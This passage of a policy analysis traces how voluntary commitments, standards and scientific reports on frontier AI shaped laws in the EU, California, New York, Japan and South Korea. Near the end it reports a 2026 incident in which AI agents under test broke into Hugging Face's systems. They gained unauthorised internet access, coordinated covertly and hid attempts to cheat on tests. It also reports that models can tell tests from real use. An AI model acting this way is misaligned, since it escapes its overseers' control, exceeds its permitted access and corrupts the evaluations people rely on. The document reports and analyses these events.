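- how it manages those risks and secures its systems
- what it publishes about its models
- how it governs itself and handles incidents
- how it marks AI-generated content
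- what safety research it funds
- how its work serves wider human interests

The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't audit them. Its first review of them, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as small firms that do not train frontier models. Most reported some form of risk testing, and the larger technology companies tended to describe more elaborate methods. Tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside a few big firms.

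The reports make companies easier to compare, and a regulator with no testing institute of its own could learn from them. But companies choose whether to take part and how much to disclose, and they can describe a careful process without revealing that a model did badly in a test. The framework also lacks the features that made FATF's reviews effective, since nobody grades the answers and no bank or customer is known to have dropped a developer for leaving a question blank.

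Japan relies on the code more than any other country. Its April 2024 guidelines for business include the Hiroshima principles for developers of advanced AI almost unchanged. The AI law that Japan's parliament passed in May 2025 requires the government to prepare guidelines consistent with international norms, and officials have presented the Hiroshima process as a leading example of those norms. The law sets no fines for developers that ignore the guidelines, so the code remains voluntary in Japan.

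The evidence from Japan is strong on two of the five questions, because the code came before the law and official documents name the process. But Japan led the writing of the code as G7 chair, and its officials already preferred flexible guidance to binding duties. The process may still have influenced Japan's domestic policy, since a government that has persuaded its allies to adopt a code would find it awkward to drop it soon afterwards.

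The G7 code has had little visible effect on law elsewhere. The Council of Europe lists it among the texts its negotiators took into account, but the resulting treaty contains no equivalent of the code's detailed requests to developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office must consider "international approaches" when it helps draw up codes of practice for general-purpose models, but the Act doesn't name the G7. More than 50 countries have joined a group that supports the G7's Hiroshima process, but members don't have to legislate.

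### When a technical standard gains legal force

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, an organisation adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and audits itself. An outside auditor can certify that it has done so. Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025.

Laws differ in how much force they give the standards they refer to. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer's safety framework to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, but it doesn't make any standard compulsory. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, went further by naming ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework as benchmarks for judging whether a company's risk management was reasonable.

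The EU offers the strongest incentive to follow a standard. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write one, their committees draft it, and the Commission checks it and publishes a reference to it in the EU's official journal. A company that follows the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough. A World Trade Organization treaty gives Codex food standards a similar advantage, but the presumption protects governments instead of companies.

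European committees can adopt an ISO text unchanged, which gives international standards a route into EU law. But they decided ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the AI Act, because it mainly covers how an organisation manages its own aims and risks, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights, so they began a separate European standard on quality management. The committees missed their original 2025 deadline for the wider set of standards. Partly for this reason, the EU's 2026 amendments gave companies more time to meet the Act's high-risk rules.

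Those standards are for systems used in areas such as hiring and medical devices. Neither they nor ISO/IEC 42001 specify how to test whether a frontier model could evade human control or help someone make a weapon, or what result would be unacceptable. A developer could therefore be certified under ISO/IEC 42001 for a well-run risk process and still set its own limits. For the most capable models, the Act lets developers rely on a code of practice until a European standard exists. Independent experts drafted that code under the AI Office and published it in July 2025.

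Kerry and colleagues want global standards bodies to give governments, companies and civil society groups from poorer countries better access, so that the standards are more legitimate and fit different needs. Access could matter a good deal if laws come to rely on the standards, because committee members would in effect help write part of the law.

ISO/IEC 42001 came before Colorado's law, and legislators named it in the text. Both facts suggest that the standard influenced the law. The evidence is weaker on whether legislators needed an international source, because they also named NIST's framework, a domestic source they could have relied on alone.

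## Did the summit commitments lead to frontier AI laws?

The promises that AI companies made in Seoul in May 2024 are closer to today's frontier AI laws than anything the OECD or the G7 has published, because the promises and the laws both centre on developers' safety frameworks. But a few companies were already writing these frameworks in 2023, and California legislators had a bill on the subject three months before the summit, so the similarity alone doesn't show that the summit led to the laws.

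### What the companies promised

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit, where leaders issued a general declaration on cooperation, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, but not China, issued a longer statement. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the ministers hoped to develop shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France.

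The companies signed a separate text, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reports 16 initial signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to 20.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. For example, a company might choose the point at which its model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company would test how close its models were to the threshold and explain how it would keep the risk below it and what it would do if that failed. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Total Telecom's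 *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* singles out this promise.

The companies kept a lot of discretion. They set their own thresholds, consulted outsiders "as appropriate" and could withhold sensitive commercial information. The text did not assign anyone to check compliance. Ministers had hoped for shared thresholds, which might have narrowed this discretion, but the statement from the French summit contained none.

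### How many companies kept the promise?

By the spring of 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The twelve included Elon Musk's xAI, which had published only a draft. It missed its own deadline for the final version and published it in August. The eight companies without a framework included IBM, Mistral and three Chinese developers. METR's total was still twelve at the end of 2025.

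The dates suggest that the Seoul promise made a difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit. The other nine published theirs afterwards, and several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. Microsoft and Amazon presented their frameworks as meeting the Seoul commitments. Some of these companies might have written one eventually, but so many probably wouldn't have finished in the same fortnight without a shared deadline.

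The frameworks themselves scored poorly. In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company with a low score isn't necessarily careless, because it may do more than it publishes, but the frameworks were supposed to let outsiders judge how well companies manage risk.

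Companies that fell short of their commitments faced little more than criticism. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a detailed safety report only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promises, but Google denied this. Four developers had agreed at the first summit to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that, before Seoul, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute access.

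The promise to halt has also weakened. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Both changes reflect the risk that a company that stops alone will fall behind those that don't. A law that applied to all developers could reduce this risk.

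### Which promises became law?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, and laws in three American states and South Korea now cover many of the same duties as the Seoul summit commitments. The table compares them duty by duty.

| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
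| Write a safety framework | Yes, and publish it | Yes; send it to the AI Office and publish a summary where needed | Yes, and publish it | Yes, and publish it | Risk-management system, with results sent to the ministry |
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assess risks before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a public summary | Yes | Yes, throughout the system's life |
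| Halt if risks stay too high | Yes | Yes | No | New York removed this duty from its bill | No |
| Use outside evaluators | Consider their results where appropriate | Usually, with exceptions | Disclose any use of them | Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 | No |
| Report serious incidents to government | No specific duty | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes; New York allows 72 hours | Monitor and respond to incidents |
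| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes | Yes | Not in New York's act | No |

Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties bind companies whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show by other means that it manages systemic risks. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

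The other penalties are far smaller. SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's law, which the governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect in January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Under it, a developer that ignores an official order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines.

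American legislators mostly adopted the Seoul promises about documents but left out the promise to halt. They twice came close to including it. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025, but the governor and legislators dropped it from the final text.

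SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so if it promises to halt at a certain threshold and doesn't, it could be fined. But the company may revise its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The risk of a fine gives cautious lawyers a stronger reason than the voluntary commitments did to limit what the company promises.

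The laws' provisions on incident reporting and whistleblower protection have no real equivalent in the Seoul text, in which companies promised only to work towards sharing information. The summit may have contributed to these laws, but legislators got a good part of the content from somewhere else.

### Europe and California had already started

The Seoul summit can't have caused the EU's main duties for frontier developers, because the EU agreed on them in December 2023, five months earlier. Under that deal, developers of models with systemic risk would have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Council of the EU gave the AI Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies announced their commitments.

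The Seoul text could still have influenced the code, because the AI Act doesn't tell developers to write a safety framework with thresholds. The experts who drafted the code added that requirement. One principle in their first draft, in November 2024, was to take account of international approaches, including methods from government AI institutes. But developers also took part in the drafting, so the experts could have learned about safety frameworks from the companies that wrote them. The evidence fits both routes, and both probably played some part.

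State senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024, before the Seoul summit. Its first version already required developers to write a safety and security protocol and to be able to shut a model down. So California did not get the idea of regulating frontier developers, or of requiring written safety plans, from the summit.

Wiener still used the voluntary promises to defend the bill. When OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, he replied that it would only require large developers to do what they had already committed to doing. He could have meant the companies' 2023 promises to the White House as well as those from Seoul. The argument didn't persuade the governor, who vetoed the bill that September.

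Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to advise on frontier AI. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency about developers' safety practices, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. SB 53 was then a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing resources. In July, Wiener added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents. The state's own experts are the most likely immediate source of these duties, given the timing and the close match with their recommendations.

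The findings at the start of SB 53 are the best evidence that the summit had an indirect effect. They state that major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators were building on an existing practice, which the Seoul deadline had expanded from three companies to twelve. Without the summit, it would have looked more like something only a few developers did.

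The Seoul summit probably made SB 53 easier to pass, but how much it helped is uncertain, and nobody can show that the bill would have failed otherwise. The three companies that had frameworks before the summit were among the leading developers, so legislators could perhaps have called the practice normal anyway. But without the summit, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI might have had more reason to fight a duty they weren't already meeting. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the ground that the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, and would stop competition from eroding them.

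In its RAISE Act, New York borrowed from California's SB 53 rather than from the Seoul summit commitments. The legislature had passed its own version, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act much closer to SB 53 and presented the result as building on California's law.

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not clearly show that the Seoul commitments led to law, although the country co-hosted the summit and its National Assembly passed the act seven months later. The act combined 19 bills, and Korean legislators had been debating the subject for years. It also requires developers to report to a ministry but not to publish a framework, which was the central promise made at Seoul.

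Britain is even stronger evidence against the idea that the commitments lead to legislation. It hosted the first summit and co-hosted the second, but has not made the companies' promises binding. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible ministry about mandatory rules in 2024, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Although a voluntary agreement can prepare the way for a law, it can also give a government a reason to delay one.

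### Did everyone copy the companies?

A rival explanation is that the summit commitments and the laws are similar because both copied the companies' own policies. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It linked dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards, and the company said it would pause if the safeguards were not ready. METR, then part of another organisation, had helped develop the idea and recommended it to other developers the same month. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. The Seoul commitments have the same basic structure, with thresholds, tests and a plan for what to do if a model crosses a threshold.

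The dates support this account of the design's origin, but governments also played a part in 2023. Before the first summit that November, the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies and published a paper on good practice. The paper included "responsible capability scaling", which is close to Anthropic's approach. Britain had announced the summit in June, so companies were developing their policies knowing that governments would soon meet on the subject. However, Anthropic's policy came before the British paper, so officials probably did not invent the idea.

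The rival account also does not easily explain the nine frameworks published after the Seoul summit. If companies had needed only a good example, Meta and Microsoft could have followed Anthropic in 2023. Instead, they published theirs when the deadline they had promised governments arrived.

Companies wrote the first frameworks to suit themselves, so legislators who start from existing practice may end up requiring what the leading companies were already willing to do. That could explain why incident reports, whistleblower protection and outside audits took longer to appear, and why American laws don't require a developer to halt. Legislators also worried about driving companies away and about banning something they couldn't define, which may also explain these outcomes.

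### What the network of institutes has produced

The summits also led governments to set up AI institutes. According to Finyear's *IA : création de l'INESIA*, the French government announced a national institute, INESIA, early in 2025 "in accordance with" priorities set by the Seoul Declaration. The institute's tasks include analysing risks to national security and helping to implement AI regulation. France had signed the declaration, so it was following a plan it had helped to make. Complying also took little effort, because INESIA coordinates four existing organisations and has no separate legal structure.

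INESIA belongs to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members first met in San Francisco in November 2024. By July 2025, members had run three joint testing exercises. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and compared their results. In the second, members tested in ten languages and found that safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. In the third, they tested whether AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and cyberattacks.

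These exercises showed that small differences in how institutes set up a test can change the result. This is a problem for regulation, because a rule that requires a model to pass a test means little if two competent testers get different results. The network also agreed on a short statement of what a good risk assessment should include.

None of the frontier laws in the table requires a developer to pass one of the network's joint tests, but some have less direct connections to the network. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, belongs to the network and can use what it learns there in its own work. South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis and includes international cooperation among the institute's tasks. The international standards that SB 53 requires developers to address could later include the network's methods.

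Much of the institutes' cooperation is bilateral. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Canadian institutes will share information on frontier risks, explore coordinated evaluations and work on technical standards. This work may influence regulators more than a summit declaration does, but its influence will be hard to trace because officials seldom record where they learned to design a test.

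### The Paris declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron chaired talks, partly by video, with about 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and others. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the resulting declaration as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It lists the Seoul commitments and the G7's Hiroshima process among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation.

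It also mentions *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal made seven weeks earlier by the leaders of more than 20 countries. The appeal followed cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. The leaders wanted mandatory testing and independent evaluation, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Britain, France and Japan, which were not among the appeal's first signatories, have all signed the Paris text.

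The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and three smaller companies, and Canada's list also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI. Four civil society organisations also signed, including LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

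BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the list of participants included no official EU representative, which is odd for a meeting about frontier rules, since the EU has the strongest ones.

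The signatories made promises in three areas:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and support independent evaluation where appropriate. They will also have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments accept that their laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage.
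- All of them will share information and early warnings about serious incidents, and governments will give whistleblowers safe and confidential channels.

The shutdown promise companies made in Paris is weaker than their earlier promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. In Paris, they promised only to have a means of stopping a model, which a company could build without ever saying when it would use it. But the Paris promise explicitly covers internal use, which matters more as developers rely on powerful unreleased models for their own research.

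In most other respects, the declaration follows existing law. California already required incident reports and whistleblower protection, and the EU had its own rules on both. The signatories also commit to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Therefore, if another country passes an incident-reporting law in 2027, its similarity to the Paris text will be poor evidence that the declaration caused the law.

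ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the French presidency described the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response to frontier risks. That claim is hard to accept because the declaration itself cites the Seoul commitments. Macron was more ambitious in an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). He spoke of creating the beginnings of frontier AI regulation and said that France would promote European rules and press the Americans, Canadians and others to do the same.

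Critics doubt that a voluntary text can achieve this. The French safety group CeSIA says that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the content but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). What happened after Seoul mostly supports him. A voluntary promise with a deadline got nine more companies to publish a document, but nobody could make the other eight publish one or make the documents good.

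Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observes that the Paris declaration sets no timetable and no penalties. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. This suggests that Japan doesn't regard its signature as a promise to legislate.

The follow-up has so far been mostly diplomatic. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore closer cooperation on testing, though the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* presents this as extending a 2024 partnership. At the end of the month, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Under the plan in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, developers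 would report incidents quickly and independent experts would check how they manage risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

Burnham also asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation, but both are voluntary. The companies that signed a separate accord with the Trump administration, including Google and Meta, have at least accepted some deadlines. They agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

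## Do scientific assessments and UN talks set the agenda for national rules?

The AI summits produced a regular scientific report as well as promises from companies. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments called for a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio became its chair. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit. Full editions followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and in February 2026, before the India summit. The UN has since set up a scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs, and the Global Dialogue, where every government can discuss the panel's findings.

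All three can affect national rules only by changing which risks and remedies lawmakers take seriously.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a team of more than 30 people writes the report. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior academics, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel whose members come from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider the comments but decide for themselves what to change.

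The International AI Safety Report does not need governments' approval, unlike the summaries of the UN climate panel. The writers can therefore finish a new edition in about a year, but a government can more easily disown findings it dislikes. The published list of countries that nominated experts includes China but not the United States. Britain has a larger role than most countries because its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

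The report makes no policy recommendations. Its stated purpose is to give policymakers evidence and leave the choices to them. This probably also makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to nominate experts to the same panel. But the report's choice of topics can still influence the agenda. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, while the 2026 edition leaves these out and concentrates on frontier AI risks, including biological weapons.

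Some of the 2026 findings are fairly concrete. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the ability to permanently escape human control. However, models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests might miss dangerous abilities.

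### The evidence dilemma

The report's best-known idea is the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may adopt an ineffective or unnecessary rule, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The dilemma can be an argument for rules that produce evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new kind of model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that the resulting disaster would cost 100 units. A strict rule would prevent the disaster but cost 10 units whether or not the danger is real. Waiting also has an expected cost of 10 units, so neither option is better. Now suppose that a duty to report tests and incidents costs 1 unit and has a 50% chance of revealing a real danger in time for the government to bring in the strict rule. Waiting with this duty in place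 has an expected cost of 6.5 units.

In this example, the reporting duty beats the other two options only if the chance of a timely warning is greater than one in nine. People who think AI could become dangerous very suddenly may therefore accept the dilemma and still want strict rules now.

### Where lawmakers have cited the report

The international report's influence on a law is best documented in California. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the experts who advised Governor Newsom after his veto of SB 1047, builds "directly upon" the international report for its account of what models can do and what risks they pose. The experts quoted the evidence dilemma and gave gaps in the evidence as their reason for considering measures such as transparency and incident reporting.

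A month later, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed SB 53 for the committee's members. Their analysis, *SB 53* (2025), begins with critics' complaint that there was too little evidence to justify regulation, and answers it by quoting the dilemma from the international report. It also uses that report's three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks from widespread reliance on AI. The California Legislature named the Californian experts' report in the findings at the start of the final act.

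The international report came before SB 53's main duties, and an official paper quotes it, so the evidence is good on three of the five questions about influence. The evidence is weaker on whether the duties had a domestic source, because SB 1047 had already included incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Newsom's veto message had asked for rules grounded in evidence. The international report seems to have given California an argument for duties that legislators already knew about.

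The report's influence is also hard to separate from that of the people behind it. Bengio had publicly supported SB 1047, and he commented on a draft of the Californian experts' report. That report's two lead writers, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, later joined the writing group for the 2026 international edition. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. In such a small field, the same ideas might have reached legislators without an international report, but they would probably have looked less authoritative coming from a few researchers than from 96 experts with an advisory panel nominated by governments.

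Legislators didn't adopt everything the evidence might have supported. The committee proposed annual outside audits from 2030, in line with the Californian experts' advice on third-party assessment, but the final act only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators.

New York's RAISE Act is a weaker case. When the bill passed the state Senate in June 2025, its sponsor, Gounardes, quoted the report's warning about hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but left out the disagreement among experts (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*). According to Bommasani and colleagues, who summarised the same edition, some experts thought such harms were decades away and others thought they could come within months. Gounardes also quoted OpenAI's statement that its latest model was close to helping novices reproduce a known biological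 threat, so he could have made his case from company documents alone.

Gounardes and the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, cited the report again in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores*. This time they used it to show that the risks were serious, but pointed to new European rules to show that safeguards were feasible. In terms of agenda-setting theory, the scientists helped define the problem, and a foreign legislature provided a reassuring example of safeguards.

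Other governments have circulated the report without basing rules on it. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources presents the findings on its page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), which also names Australia's representative on the advisory panel. Britain, whose officials help produce the report, still has no frontier AI law.

### The UN's scientific panel

Most governments nominated nobody to the international report's advisory panel, while the UN's version is meant to serve all governments. UN General Assembly resolution *A/RES/79/325* (26 August 2025) requires the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs on particular subjects when it sees a need. The Panel presents the annual report to the Global Dialogue and updates the General Assembly on its work up to twice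 a year, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*.

The panel's mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, although some of the risks that most worry governments concern weapons and national security. The panel also has to work from existing research, with no right to test models or demand companies' records, so it depends heavily on what developers and national institutes disclose.

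| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | Governments at the Bletchley summit | The UN General Assembly |
| Who writes it | A team under Bengio, with advice from national nominees | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appointed |
| Who supports the work | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila | Staff from several UN bodies |
| Subject | Emerging risks from general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military |
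| Do governments approve the findings? | No | No |

The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The Secretary-General chose the list and put it to the General Assembly as a whole.

No government asked for a vote on the resolution that created the panel, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one on the panel's membership. The General Assembly voted 117 to two in favour, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not record a position. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that a vote had been held.

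According to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, the United States argued that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate, and Ukraine abstained because of the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. Replacing that member could resolve Ukraine's objection but not the American one, which applies to any UN panel that assesses AI.

### What the panel has found

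The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The panel's main warning is that safeguards are failing to keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes its own version of the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers need science to govern AI well but may get firm findings only after the chance to use them has passed.

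The two assessments' agreement on this dilemma gives governments weaker evidence than two independent opinions would. Bengio chairs one assessment and co-chairs the other with the journalist Maria Ressa, and both draw on much the same research.

The panel's case for independent evaluation bears more directly on national rules. In *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, Phillips (2026), a patent attorney, summarises the panel's reasoning that without rigorous outside assessment of the kind medicines and aircraft go through, the public largely has to trust developers' goodwill. Test scores don't solve the problem, because a model may have memorised published answers. The panel found that evaluation methods were underdeveloped and that the institutions needed for independent assessment were still "embryonic" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Why the UN’s first scientific report on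 AI wants governments to act*).

The finding that safety currently depends on goodwill comes close to a recommendation, even though the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. A reader who accepts it will probably want someone to check safety. But the finding leaves open who should check and whether a bad result should stop a release, the choices on which frontier laws differ most.

The panel gave more detail after a serious incident that summer. Between May and July, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that around 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for the purpose, gained internet access without permission and hid their attempts to cheat on cybersecurity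 tests.

On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the breach. In a statement on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long expected to lead to a loss of control had now occurred together in a real system: a goal that people did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

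The panel offered two explanations, which point towards different rules. The immediate one was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which calls for better-protected test environments. The panel worried more about the second, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If that is right, a regulator would also have to look at how companies train their models, because better protections alone might fail once agents understood them well enough to plan around them.

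The incident doesn't quite refute the international report's February judgement that existing systems couldn't permanently escape control. People did stop these agents, and the panel defines loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel didn't predict a severe loss of control either. Still, a legislator who relied only on the February edition would have had an outdated picture within six months. Shorter briefs help with this, but they get less scientific review than the annual reports.

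The 22-country appeal for control of frontier models, which also called for exploring a new international institution, came out on the same day as the panel's brief. The breach more likely prompted both than the brief prompted the appeal, because leaders already knew about the breach and must have agreed most of their text before the brief came out.

### What happened at the Global Dialogue

The Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. Delegates had received the panel's preliminary report only five days earlier, so it can't have had much effect on the positions governments brought.

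Governments focused mostly on capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI. Most other participating groups put safety first. The three scholars found that universal access to AI technology, together with the ability to set conditions on that access, was the theme most likely to produce commitments. Governments often called for some coordination of rules, but they said little about where countries might deal with AI as a threat to peace or security.

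The panel's figures help explain the governments' priorities. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters. A government with no frontier developer in its territory has little use for rules on training frontier models, and may reasonably care more about whether its hospitals and schools can use AI at all.

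The gap between capacity-building and safety may be smaller than the speeches suggested. According to Phillips, the panel also found that most of the world lacks the expertise to inspect the AI tools it depends on. Training evaluators in Kenya or Peru would count as capacity-building and would also give those countries a way to check developers' safety claims. A programme that spends its money on data centres and cheap access would also count as capacity-building, but it would do much less for safety.

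The Dialogue's co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) identifies child protection as one of the most prominent recurring themes. This theme could lead to national rules, though mostly for chatbots and social media rather than for testing frontier models. The General Assembly has a meeting scheduled for 15 December 2026, and the Dialogue's second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The next co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on which areas of AI governance to prioritise.

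### Does a shared evidence base make a difference?

António Guterres has argued that the panel will let every country take part on an equal footing, whatever its technological capacity (AP (2026)). A ministry without its own testing institute can now quote an independent assessment instead of relying on a company's account of its own model. The assessment also makes it harder for a government to justify inaction by claiming that nobody has studied the risks. California's committee used the international report to answer people who thought it was too early to regulate.

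Legislators in California had already wanted to regulate since early 2024 and went looking for evidence that would help them, as reformers in Germany did with the PISA results. A government that doesn't want frontier rules can accept every finding in the assessments and still conclude that voluntary measures are enough. It can even justify this by citing the evidence dilemma, which includes a warning against acting too soon.

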